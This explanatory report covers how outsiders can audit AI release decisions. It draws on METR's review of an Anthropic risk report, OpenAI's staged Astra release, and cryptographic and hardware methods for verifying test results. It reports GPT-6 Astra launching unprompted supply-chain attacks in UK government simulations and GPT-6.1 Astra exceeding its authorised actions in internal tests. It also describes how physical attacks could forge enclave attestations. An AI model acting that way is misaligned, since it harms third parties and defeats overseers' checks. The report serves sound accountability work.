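METR began its review on March 6 and sent Anthropic two versions of it on April 27. One covers the risk report as it stood then, and METR (2026) recommends that readers use that version. The other allows for changes METR expected Anthropic to make.

The main difference between the original and updated reviews concerns one person. Anthropic had written that none of the 16 participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five who changed their answers had never directly answered the question when Anthropic followed up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought the accurate description was that 15 people had put the chance below 50% and one hadn't answered. The original review lists this as a significant issue with how Anthropic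 presented its evidence. The updated review drops it, along with a minor complaint that the report had left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements to the model's tools.

Both versions contain all of METR's other objections. Anyone who quotes the updated review's clean rating for the presentation of evidence is quoting a judgement on corrections that Anthropic had not yet made. A later correction also can't change what people had already read. If the executives were told that nobody thought the model met the threshold, they saw a slightly more clear-cut result than the survey produced.

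### Anthropic's August report and its Claude reviewer

The next risk report, published on August 14, 2026, covers events up to July 15. In it, Anthropic said it had raised the misalignment rating to "low" because of the recent cybersecurity incidents. It added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", and that it had raised the rating because of uncertainty.

thezvi didn't accept this. One of the report's own claims is that the risk from misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose is low, so in his view the total can't be very low. He also doubts that the labels have strict definitions. That is a problem for an auditor, who can't check whether a rating permitted a decision unless the company has written down what each rating permits. As for the practical effect, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported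 that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly.

Anthropic asked Mythos 5, the Claude model that reviewed the draft, whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. Mythos 5 found the misalignment section candid and largely faithful, but judged one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also pointed out that the argument relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training that had failed repeatedly. Anthropic said that both points would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, and published the report with the criticisms attached.

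A review like this can cover informal material that would take people weeks to read. This one revealed a dispute among staff over the risk rating. Such dissent belongs in a release file and rarely reaches outsiders. An outside auditor could use the review as a list of leads, starting with the messages in which staff argued about the rating.

A review by Mythos 5 can't make the report independent. Anthropic trained the model, set its question, decided what it could read and published its answer. The conflict of interest is also unusually direct, as the model noted, because the question was how far to trust Claude models. If Mythos 5 were misaligned in a way that mattered, its opinion on this section would be especially unreliable. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how often such a reviewer misses something serious. Anthropic could measure this by removing important facts from several copies of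 a draft and counting how many of the omissions the model flags.

### Two decisions about Astra

OpenAI made public much of its decision about releasing GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, 2026, it said it couldn't rule out that the model would reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety rules, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at that level. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Two days later, OpenAI began giving the model to a limited group of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow "over the coming days". The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

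On September 28 the UK's AISI published results from a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In a simulation, the model carried out a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) in 29.2% of runs, against targets outside its task and without being asked. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. This is valuable evidence from outside the company. But AISI published it more than three weeks after the rollout began, and the date doesn't show whether OpenAI's executives had the figure when they decided to release the model. The test also didn't include the filters used in the public version.

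Much less is public about GPT-6.1 Astra. The same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release it had planned for October. According to Reuters' account of the story, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

| Part of the release file | GPT-6 Astra, released in stages | GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in force | OpenAI named the threshold, but outsiders can't confirm how it applied the rule | Outsiders can't tell whether a rule required this or executives chose it |
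| Evidence the executives saw | Outsiders can read AISI's results, but can't tell what the executives had read | A press account describes the test result, without the test |
| Dissent and exceptions | Not confirmable | Not confirmable |
| Conditions | Anyone with access can try the public version's refusals, but not check who has the full version | Outsiders can't see whether staff still use the model |
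| Version | Outsiders can't match the version AISI tested to the one on sale | There is no released version to compare |

An outsider could confirm the order of the announcements in the staged release and some of that model's behaviour. For the shelved model, an outsider could confirm only whether a model of that name went on sale. Neither record shows that the decision followed from the evidence. The planned second stage of Transluce's work at OpenAI will cover how test results inform release decisions, and it might eventually provide some of this missing information.

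### Why a decision to withhold needs checking

A decision to withhold a model is worth auditing because a company can have several reasons for it, and safety is the one that makes the company look best. The model might be too expensive to run, or more valuable as a private tool. "Withheld" can also mean only that the public doesn't have the model.

Anthropic, for example, uses its Model 2 internally but has no plans to release it. On CoBench, a set of past technical problems at Anthropic that the model has to diagnose, Model 2 solved 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85%. When the August report came out, Model 2 had not been through all the tests Anthropic runs before a public release.

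Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before using it widely, and began with a limited deployment in places with better controls. But it acknowledges that reviews at this stage are much shorter, consist mostly of discussions among key people, and rely largely or entirely on evidence from older checkpoints. thezvi was very happy that the review exists, but suggested that the main review should perhaps happen at this stage, since internal use could be the greatest danger. He could also think of several good reasons for keeping Model 2 private: it might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up competitors if released. An auditor would need to know which reason applied. If Anthropic considers the model too dangerous for customers, the file should show much tighter limits on its use by staff.

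Auditors need to check those limits as well. In April 2026, Anthropic announced in its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview that it would not make the model generally available. That month, an outside tip led the company to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an access key, which they used to run models outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks, they could reach Mythos Preview this way, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic closed the gap the day it found out, and reported that nobody had taken the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or reached customer data. An auditor who had read only the decision to withhold the model would have missed this access, so the file for a withheld model should include records of who actually used it.

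### A release file with one document missing

The invented password case can show how much depends on a single record. The company's policy, in force since March 1, forbids releasing a model that misuses passwords in more than 1% of test runs with its safeguards on. On June 2, staff retest checkpoint 41 and find misuse in 1 of 400 runs. The next day, the executives get a memo with this result and the checkpoint number. A researcher objects by email that the company should wait a month, and a colleague replies that the monitor works. On June 4, the chief executive approves the release on condition that the monitor runs everywhere. The company releases the model on June 9, and the logs show that the monitor was running everywhere at the time.

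The auditor then asks for the build record, which would show which checkpoint the company put into the product, but nobody can find it. The training team's calendar lists a short round of training for June 6, two days after the approval, to make the model refuse fewer harmless requests.

Most of the auditor's findings still hold. The retest figure is correct for checkpoint 41. The executives had that figure and had seen the objection before they decided, and they followed their own rule on the information they had. But the auditor can no longer support the company's statement in its risk report that the released model met the 1% limit, because the model on sale may be either checkpoint 41 or a later one that nobody tested and the chief executive never approved. If the researcher's email had gone missing instead, the auditor could still have supported the claim about the limit and would have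 lost only the finding that the executives knew of the objection.

The auditor can rerun the test on the model now in use. If the model misuses the password once in 400 runs, that's good news for its users, but the company had no such result for that model on June 9.

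## Proving results without revealing the evidence

The auditor who couldn't find the build record needed to know whether two files, checkpoint 41 and the model on sale, were the same. Someone could have settled this by computing a short code from each file and comparing the codes, without looking inside either file. Cryptographers have extended this idea into more powerful tools that let a company prove a fact about a document or a model while keeping most of it secret. These tools could replace some of the trust that readers must place in a redacted report, though each tool proves something narrower than people often assume.

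### Fixing a report before opening it

A hash function turns any text or file into a code of fixed length, often 64 characters. Changing a single comma produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. A company can therefore publish the code of a document to commit itself to that exact document without showing it to anyone, which is called a cryptographic commitment.

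A single code for a whole report isn't much use with redactions, because the company would have to reveal everything before anyone could check anything. A hash tree gets round this. Suppose the full report on the password test has eight parts. The company computes a code for each part, h1 to h8, and then hashes the codes together in pairs until only one is left:

h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4), h56 = H(h5, h6), h78 = H(h7, h8)

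h1234 = H(h12, h34), h5678 = H(h56, h78)

root = H(h1234, h5678)

On June 9 the company publishes only the root. In September it decides to reveal part 3, which contains the test results. It hands over the text and three sibling codes, h4, h12 and h5678. A reader hashes part 3 to get h3, combines that with h4 to get h34, adds h12 to get h1234, and adds h5678 to get a root. If this matches the root from June, part 3 reads exactly as it did on June 9. The other seven parts stay secret.

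The number of sibling codes grows slowly with the number of transcripts. A company needs nine codes to open one of 400 transcripts, and would need 29 to open one of the 481 million in Anthropic's widened search.

The check shows that part 3 is unaltered, but not that it's true. If the company wrote "12 bad runs" in June when the real number was 32, the false figure will still pass the check. A company could also write two reports, publish both roots without explanation, and later open only the flattering one. Each root therefore needs a label describing what it covers, posted publicly where the company can't quietly delete it. The company can also refuse to open any part, since the method can't force it to.

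Even so, commitments take little effort and would help auditors. If the company publishes a root for all 400 transcripts before the auditor draws a sample, it can't tidy up the selected transcripts afterward. It could also commit to its release limit before testing begins, so that an auditor could confirm months later that nobody had loosened the 1% limit after seeing the results.

### Why short entries need random values

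When the company opened part 3, the reader also received h4, the code of part 4. Suppose part 4 contains only "Crashed runs: 7". The reader can find the number by computing the codes of "Crashed runs: 0", "Crashed runs: 1" and so on up to 400, and checking which one matches h4, which takes a laptop almost no time. If the hidden entry is a yes or a no, two attempts are enough.

To prevent this, the company adds a long random value to each part before hashing it, and reveals that value only if it opens the part. With 128 random bits, a reader would have to try about 3 × 10^38 combinations for every guess at the text. Each part needs its own random value, because otherwise opening one part would expose the others to guessing. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for proving the replies of commercial AI services, builds a random value into every entry of its hash tree.

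### Signatures that survive redaction

An ordinary digital signature stops working if anyone removes a word from the signed document. A redactable signature lets someone remove whole parts and still prove that the signer approved the rest. In a simple version, the signer signs the root of a hash tree.

Suppose the auditor signs the root of an eight-part audit report, and the company then removes part 6. The company publishes the other seven parts with their random values, and puts h6 in place of part 6. Readers recompute the root and check the auditor's signature. They then know that the company removed only part 6 and that the other seven parts are as the auditor wrote them. METR had to compare two texts to give readers the same assurance about Anthropic's pilot sabotage report.

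Some signature schemes hide that anything has been removed, which may suit a medical record but would be a bad choice for an audit. Others let the signer mark parts that can't be removed, which an auditor could use to protect its conclusions and the redaction summary statement. The signature doesn't protect against changes the auditor was pressured to make before signing, so the contract terms on editing are still needed.

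### A test inside a protected processor

A commitment can't show that a figure came from a real test, because an employee can type any figure into a report. A trusted execution environment can come closer to showing this. It is a protected part of a processor that runs a program on data the machine's owner can't read. The processor encrypts the program's memory and holds a secret signing key controlled by its manufacturer's security system. On request, it signs a message, called a hardware attestation, that contains the code of the program it is running. Relying on this attestation requires trust in the chip and its manufacturer, instead of the trust in the company's honesty that a company attestation requires.

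*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to run an AI audit when the company doesn't want to hand over its model and the auditor doesn't want to hand over the test.

The company and the auditor first inspect the program that will run the audit, and each computes a hash of it. The protected processor loads the program, which creates a new encryption key. The processor then signs a message containing the program's hash and the key. Both sides check the signature and compare the hash with the one they computed. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, they know that only this program can decrypt what they encrypt with that key.

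The company now sends its encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test and scoring program. Inside the processor, the program decrypts all three, computes a code for each, and runs the test in a sandbox so that neither the model nor the test can tamper with the rest. It outputs only a single overall result. The processor signs a message that links this result to the three codes, and the program publishes the message in a public log. In the password case, the log would link the codes of the original checkpoint and the test to a result of 12 in 400.

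The prototype ran on Nitro Enclaves, a protected environment that Amazon offers on its cloud servers. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language.

The system worked, but it was very slow. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for a version of the model on an ordinary GPU (the chip that normally runs AI models). If each of the 400 password runs needed 5,000 tokens of output, the enclave would take about 12.6 days and the GPU less than three hours. The paper's price table lists 100,000 tokens at $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, which makes the enclave about 48 times as expensive. The paper gives the extra cost over a GPU as 21.7 times, but that figure is for the ordinary processor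 without an enclave.

At those prices the 400 runs would still cost only about $116, so time and memory are bigger obstacles than money. GPUs with a protected mode should help a great deal. Schnabl and colleagues think such GPUs could reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

The compressed model got 51.4% right on the general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. In the design, the protected processor itself compresses the model and signs a message identifying the original. This proves where the compressed model came from, but not that it behaves the same. Compression could easily change how often a model misuses a password, so if the version that customers will use fits in the machine, an auditor should test that version.

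### Pilots with developers and government institutes

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for working with data its owners don't want to share, tried this in a small test in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AISI. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the setup, which used the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 GPU. GPT-2, an open model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's own model, and the questions came from a public biology dataset. Because neither the model nor the questions were secret, the test showed mainly that the parts could work together.

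In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test one of its proprietary models in a protected GPU environment. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* gives more detail. AVERI, which works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts. Neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

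Calling a Flash-Lite model "frontier-class" is generous, but this time both sides had real secrets to protect. The US government's CAISI has also signed a research agreement with OpenMined on evaluations where the model, the data or the benchmark has to stay confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

Double-blind testing would be particularly useful for checking fixes. In a protected processor, the auditor can reuse the same cases after each attempted fix and tell the company only the score, so the company never sees cases it could train on. But the company can't spot the auditor's mistakes either. If a missing file made half the tasks impossible, the company's engineers would probably notice it in the transcripts, but they wouldn't have access to them.

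### Who has access to the machine

Schnabl and colleagues relied on encrypted memory to keep out physical attackers. Since 2025, researchers have published several physical attacks on processors that encrypt memory, in which someone with access to the machine interferes with the connection between the processor and its memory. Some attacks expose protected data, and some recover the keys that sign the attestations, which lets the attacker sign a false result that looks genuine.

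These attacks take skill and time alone with the hardware, so someone renting a server from a large cloud company for ordinary work wouldn't worry about them. In an AI audit, though, the people with access to the machine may work for the company under audit. For example, Google DeepMind's pilot ran on Google's own cloud. There's no reason to think anyone interfered with it, but because Google owned both the model and the machines, the evaluators had to trust it to some extent. It would be better to run such audits in a neutral data centre.

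Running the audit on processors from several manufacturers also makes a false result harder to produce, because an attacker would have to break all of them. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that breaking any one of them is then enough to leak the model or the test.

The company could also stop the audit. The design doesn't cover attacks that block communication, so whoever controls the network connection might keep an unwelcome result from reaching the public log. Registering every audit in the log before it starts could make a missing result easy to notice.

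### Proofs that don't depend on a chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that a computation gave a stated result without revealing its secret inputs, and no manufacturer has to vouch for the result. The company writes out the model's calculation as a very large set of equations, fills in the values from an actual run, and proves that the values satisfy every equation.

Checking all the equations would take too long and would reveal the model. Many systems instead encode the values as polynomials, which are formulas with terms such as x² and x³. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than one million points, so if the company has cheated, its polynomial differs from the correct one at nearly every point. A checker who picks a point at random from 2^124 possibilities has less than one chance in 10^31 of missing the difference. The company must commit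 to its polynomial before it learns the point, and random masking values keep the polynomial's value there from revealing anything about the weights.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to apply such proofs to test results. A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. The company converts its model into equations, runs the test questions as usual, and produces a proof for each answer. Each proof includes a code that identifies the weights, so a reader can confirm that the same model gave all the answers. The company can publish all the answers with their proofs and let readers work out the score, or build a further proof that reveals only the score.

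The model can answer immediately and the company can produce the proof later, perhaps only if somebody asks for it. South and colleagues call this "predict, then prove".

Their largest demonstrations were tiny by current standards. For a language model with about 250,000 parameters, one proof took about 46 minutes, and the model needs a separate proof for each token it generates. Checking the proof took under three seconds.

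In an agent test like the password case, the model reads files from a simulated network, so the company would have to prove the model's answers and also that the network returned the right files and the scoring program counted correctly. If the instructions stay secret as well, readers learn only that a model scored 3% on some test. South and colleagues say that results on a private benchmark are "information-free in a vacuum", and the redacted system card has the same basic problem.

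### From 250,000 parameters to 400 billion

Researchers have made these proofs much faster since then. In 2024, a system called zkLLM could prove a run of a model with up to 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) later measured zkLLM at 388 seconds on a 7-billion-parameter model.

Llama 4 Maverick appears to be the largest language model with a published zero-knowledge proving time. This open model from Meta has about 400 billion parameters and uses roughly 17 billion of them for each token. Anthropic and academic collaborators proved its outputs with FlashProve, a research prototype they released in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100. A proof for a 1,024-token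 request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 to 21 seconds.

An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At FlashProve's rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), another system from the same month, handles longer texts. Solberg reports proving 4,096 tokens from the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds, and 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds, on a single GPU. But the proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. Solberg recommends the current version for auditors of models whose weights are already public.

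| System | Model | Parameters | Proving speed | Keeps the weights secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues (2024) | nanoGPT | About 250,000 | 46 minutes per token | Yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 388 seconds per run | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | About 400 billion | About 110 tokens per second | Yes |

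The speeds are only roughly comparable because the systems ran on different machines and checked different things. In FlashProve's main benchmark, for example, each proof checked one generated token, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. The team also tried checking every token in the reply and measured no loss of speed, but Solberg notes that this option applies a looser standard to each token.

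FlashProve still needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary software to process the same text. That's far too much for a service with millions of customers, but an auditor checking a few hundred test runs might well accept it. The limit of 1,024 tokens is a more serious problem, because some of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation ran to millions of tokens. Even if FlashProve kept its speed on long texts, which is unlikely, a transcript of three million tokens would take more than seven hours.

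### The model in the proof isn't quite the model in use

Companies normally run language models with floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers during the calculation. The rounding can vary with the hardware and with how many requests the server handles at once. FlashProve and Sable avoid this by proving the computations of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, but this version sometimes produces different words from the original.

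The differences are small for each token but add up quickly. Solberg reports that the most likely next token in FlashProve's version differed from that in the usual 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If each token had an independent 7% chance of differing, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in a thousand times. Ticong reports that when FlashProve's team compared 192 replies from the ordinary version with the whole-number version's most likely tokens, none matched at every position.

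So a company that tests its usual model can rarely produce an exact FlashProve proof of the same transcripts. It could use the looser standard, which allows some departures from the whole-number version's preferred tokens, but the resulting proof gives a narrower assurance. For an exact proof, it has to test the whole-number version, whose misuse rate may be different. The cleanest solution would be to give customers the whole-number version too, but that would mean some loss of quality. In Solberg's tests, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B was 8.3% worse on a standard measure of how well a model predicts text.

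Song proposes proving random samples of the company's normal calculations instead, with an allowance for rounding. Under the default settings, a reply would pass even if the company had skipped just under half the work. Reducing that share to just under a tenth requires 2,073 samples rather than 315. Song argues that most realistic cheating, such as switching to a cheaper model, affects far more than half the calculation. That may be right, but the proposal is a preprint by one independent researcher, and some of its security arguments are unresolved.

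The software also needs checking. FlashProve uses a proof assistant to verify its protocol, but warns that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code might not match exactly. An error in the program that checks proofs could cause it to accept a false one.

### Linking the tested model to the one customers receive

A proof about checkpoint 41 is of little use to a customer who may be talking to a different checkpoint. To address this, the company can publish a code that identifies the weights it tested, then use either a hardware proof or a zero-knowledge proof to show that a customer's reply came from weights with the same code. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes proving which version of a model is running as commercially useful and technically feasible with current methods.

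In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the customer's prompt goes to a protected processor that starts only if the model's code matches the code in the audit log. The reply comes with a signed message linking it to the audit result. South and colleagues suggest that customers could instead challenge the company to use zero-knowledge proofs to show that particular replies came from the audited model. If the company secretly uses another model for one reply in 20, 60 random challenges have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those replies. This requires the company to store the data needed for a proof before it knows which replies customers will challenge.

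With such a system, the auditor could have found out whether the company had released checkpoint 41 despite the missing build record. But a code for the weights doesn't cover the rest of the product, such as whether the monitor was running or which instructions the company had added to the customer's prompt. A service that sends some requests to another model, as Fable 5 does, would need a proof for each model and for the rule that chooses between them. No company seems to offer anything like this yet, and Anthropic hasn't announced plans to add FlashProve to its commercial services.

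Auditors who have the weights can use methods that need less computation. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations as it writes a reply. Someone with the same model can repeat the calculation and check whether the fingerprints roughly agree, which reveals changes to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a protocol for people without the weights, in which the company commits to all the values in a calculation and reveals a few of them. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds, but this spot check gives weaker assurance than a full proof.

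### Comparing answers statistically

If the company won't provide proofs, an auditor can still compare the outputs of two services. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as the standard statistical problem of deciding whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution.

The auditor sends each prompt to both services several times, with the same settings, and measures how similar the answers are within each service and between the two. If both services run the same model, answers from different services should be about as similar as answers from the same one. To see how large a gap could arise by chance, the auditor can pool the answers to each prompt, split them at random into two groups many times, and repeat the measurement for each split. The test needs no access to the model's internals.

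*DiFR* (2025) describes another method, the rank-based uniformity test, for auditors who can run a trusted copy of the model themselves. For each prompt, they collect one answer from the service and typically 100 from their own copy. They score every answer by the probability the copy assigns to its words, then find where the service's answer ranks. If the models are the same, the service's answer should be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. Over 1,000 prompts, about 100 of the service's answers should then land in the lowest tenth, and 200 would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

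For a closed model, the auditor can collect answers from the tested checkpoint during the audit and compare them with the public service's answers after release. The prompts should look like ordinary customer requests and come from ordinary accounts. Otherwise the company could recognise them and send them to the tested checkpoint, even if customers get a different model.

These tests are good at detecting a cheaper or heavily compressed model but much worse at detecting a small change in behaviour. Suppose the extra training on June 6 raised password misuse from 0.25% to 3% and changed nothing else. Thousands of everyday questions would show no difference between the two checkpoints. To detect the change, the auditor would have to run the password test itself hundreds of times on each version. A test that finds no difference therefore can't prove that two models are identical. If a test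 does find a difference, the cause may be only a new filter or different instructions.

### What each technique can support

For a fix, the company could prove that the old model misused the password in 12 of 400 runs and the new one in 1 of 400, using the same test code. It might also want to prove that it did the extra training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) develops zero-knowledge proofs of training and tests them on models of up to 13 billion parameters. On the largest model, it took about 131 seconds to prove the parts of the calculation that the method covers for a 512-token sample. A proof that the training took place still wouldn't show that it worked on unfamiliar cases.

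These techniques can't verify most of the release decision. A cryptographic commitment can show that a memo existed by a certain date, but no cryptographic proof can show that the executives read it or that they had good reasons for their decision.

A flawless proof of the 3% figure, like a successful replication, can't show that the test was any good. South and colleagues acknowledge that a proof of an evaluation is only as useful as the evaluation itself.

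None of these techniques can show that a company has reported everything, including a harsher test that staff ran and then dropped. The company can reduce suspicion by committing in advance to a numbered list of planned tests and then accounting for each one. But the scheme doesn't record tests run on machines outside it, so an auditor would have to find those by looking through computing records or talking to the staff.

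| Technique | Test result | Fix | Release decision | Shows that the test was good? | Shows that the company reported unfavourable runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment or redactable signature | The figure hasn't changed since the company committed to it | The description of the fix and the retest figures haven't changed | The limit, the memo and the objections haven't changed since a given date | No | No |
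| Trusted execution environment | This model got this score on this test, if the processor is secure | The old and new models got these scores on the same test | The protected server is running the model with the approved code | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | This model got this score on this test, usually in a whole-number version | The old and new models got these scores, and possibly that certain training took place | A particular reply came from the model with the approved code | No | No |
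| Statistical identity test | Nothing about the score, only whether the public service still answers like the tested model | Whether the public service answers like the fixed model, apart from rare behaviour | Whether the released model differs noticeably from the approved one | No | No |

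## Intermediaries who see the full record

Cryptographic proofs can't replace someone who reads the instructions, the transcripts and the staff's messages. A company that won't publish this material may still show it to an intermediary, a body that sees the full record and tells the public what conclusions the record supports. Companies similarly open their files to financial auditors, potential buyers and product-testing laboratories, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

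In the password case, the intermediary might publish only this: "The 3% figure matches the transcripts. The records don't show that the released model met the company's 1% limit." Readers learn nothing about the simulated network or the executives' memo, and they can't check either sentence, so they have to rely on the intermediary's competence, access and independence.

An intermediary without technical skill could count all 400 transcripts correctly but miss that the model didn't open the file containing the ban on touching the machine. A skilled intermediary is little use if the company can end the visit when asked for the missing build record. An intermediary that hopes to be hired again next year might understand that the records don't support the 1% claim but write only that "documentation could be improved".

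Outside readers can't distinguish any of these failures from a clean report, so they have to judge the arrangement itself, starting with who gave the intermediary access and who could have revoked it.

### Institutes, regulators and private auditors

Government institutes have information that private auditors don't. AISI explains that working out how a model could lead to serious harm often requires highly sensitive information about specific routes to harm and the people who might take them. A private biosecurity group can test whether a model gives good advice about a pathogen, but it may not know which groups are trying to obtain one. Government institutes also don't need fees from developers.

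However, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, work through voluntary agreements and can't force a company to hand over a model. AISI also sees itself as a "constructive partner" to developers and a source of advice for the government, so its most important findings may never reach the public. Governments also have their own interests. CAISI, for example, is part of the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business.

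The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, and if those aren't enough to assess compliance, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company also can't exclude the Commission from later evaluations because of a bad finding. But the Commission has had these powers for only a few months. It must also protect the trade secrets it obtains, so the public may learn little more than the outcome of an evaluation.

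Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, to do most of the auditing, because governments may lack the expertise, staff and agility to do it alone. Several of these authors have an interest in this conclusion because they work for organisations that would do the auditing, including METR and Apollo Research. Still, it's hard to see who else could do it soon. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom campaigns for independent verification, told NPR that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

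Private auditors usually depend on the company for access. The EU's option of appointing outside experts could solve this problem, because the Commission would use its power to get access for people with the skills to do the audit.

### What companies may leave out under state law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

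A company may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the removed text for five years. The rule doesn't entitle anyone outside the company to read that text, but the five years give the state's attorney general time to demand it in a lawsuit.

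The redaction rule also has a large gap. Because the law requires only summaries of the assessments, a company can leave an awkward result out of the summary and have no redaction to justify. The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should deter the worst omissions, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's redaction rule is therefore probably close to California's. As introduced, the RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire outside auditors, but lawmakers removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York's financial services regulator may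 still add reporting and publication requirements.

Illinois kept the audit provision in SB 315, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers.

| Law | What it makes public | Who may read the full text | How long it must be kept | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | The developer's framework, and a report with each new model | No outsider by right | 5 years | Since January 1, 2026 |
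| RAISE Act, New York | The developer's safety protocols | Probably as in California | Probably as in California | Main duties from January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | The same kinds of document as in California, plus a summary of each audit and the redacted audit report | The auditor | 5 years for redacted passages, and for the audit report as long as a model is deployed plus 5 years | From January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
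| SB 813, California | The state's criteria for approving auditors | The approved auditor, for its own annual report to the state | 5 years for passages the auditor redacts | The state must set up the scheme by January 1, 2028 |
| AB 1405, California | Auditors' registration details | The audited company and the auditor, for the audit report | At least 10 years | From January 1, 2029 |

### The Illinois audit

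Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor must state whether the company substantially complied with the section of the act that contains most of the act's duties, including the ban on misleading statements and the rule on redactions. An auditor could therefore conclude that a redaction hides something embarrassing rather than a trade secret, and report it as a violation. This requirement may be the most useful part of the law for readers of redacted reports.

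The company publishes the audit report and makes the redactions. The state doesn't get an unredacted copy either. Under the act, the emergency management agency and the attorney general receive the redacted version and can request access to a version "with redactions". Another section exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom of information requests, so lawmakers apparently expected the agencies to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during an investigation, but they created no routine way to do so. If the company removes the auditor's criticism of its redactions, the act gives the auditor no right to publish that criticism elsewhere.

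The company may also restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to read everything on its premises. These precautions are sensible for a description of a security weakness, but a ban on notes would make it nearly impossible to review 400 long transcripts carefully.

A pass may also be less reassuring than it sounds. The audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, so the auditor doesn't have to test a model. A company could pass by following a weak framework or fail by missing a detail of a demanding one. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but evaluators told NPR that there are no standards even for how they should work with AI companies.

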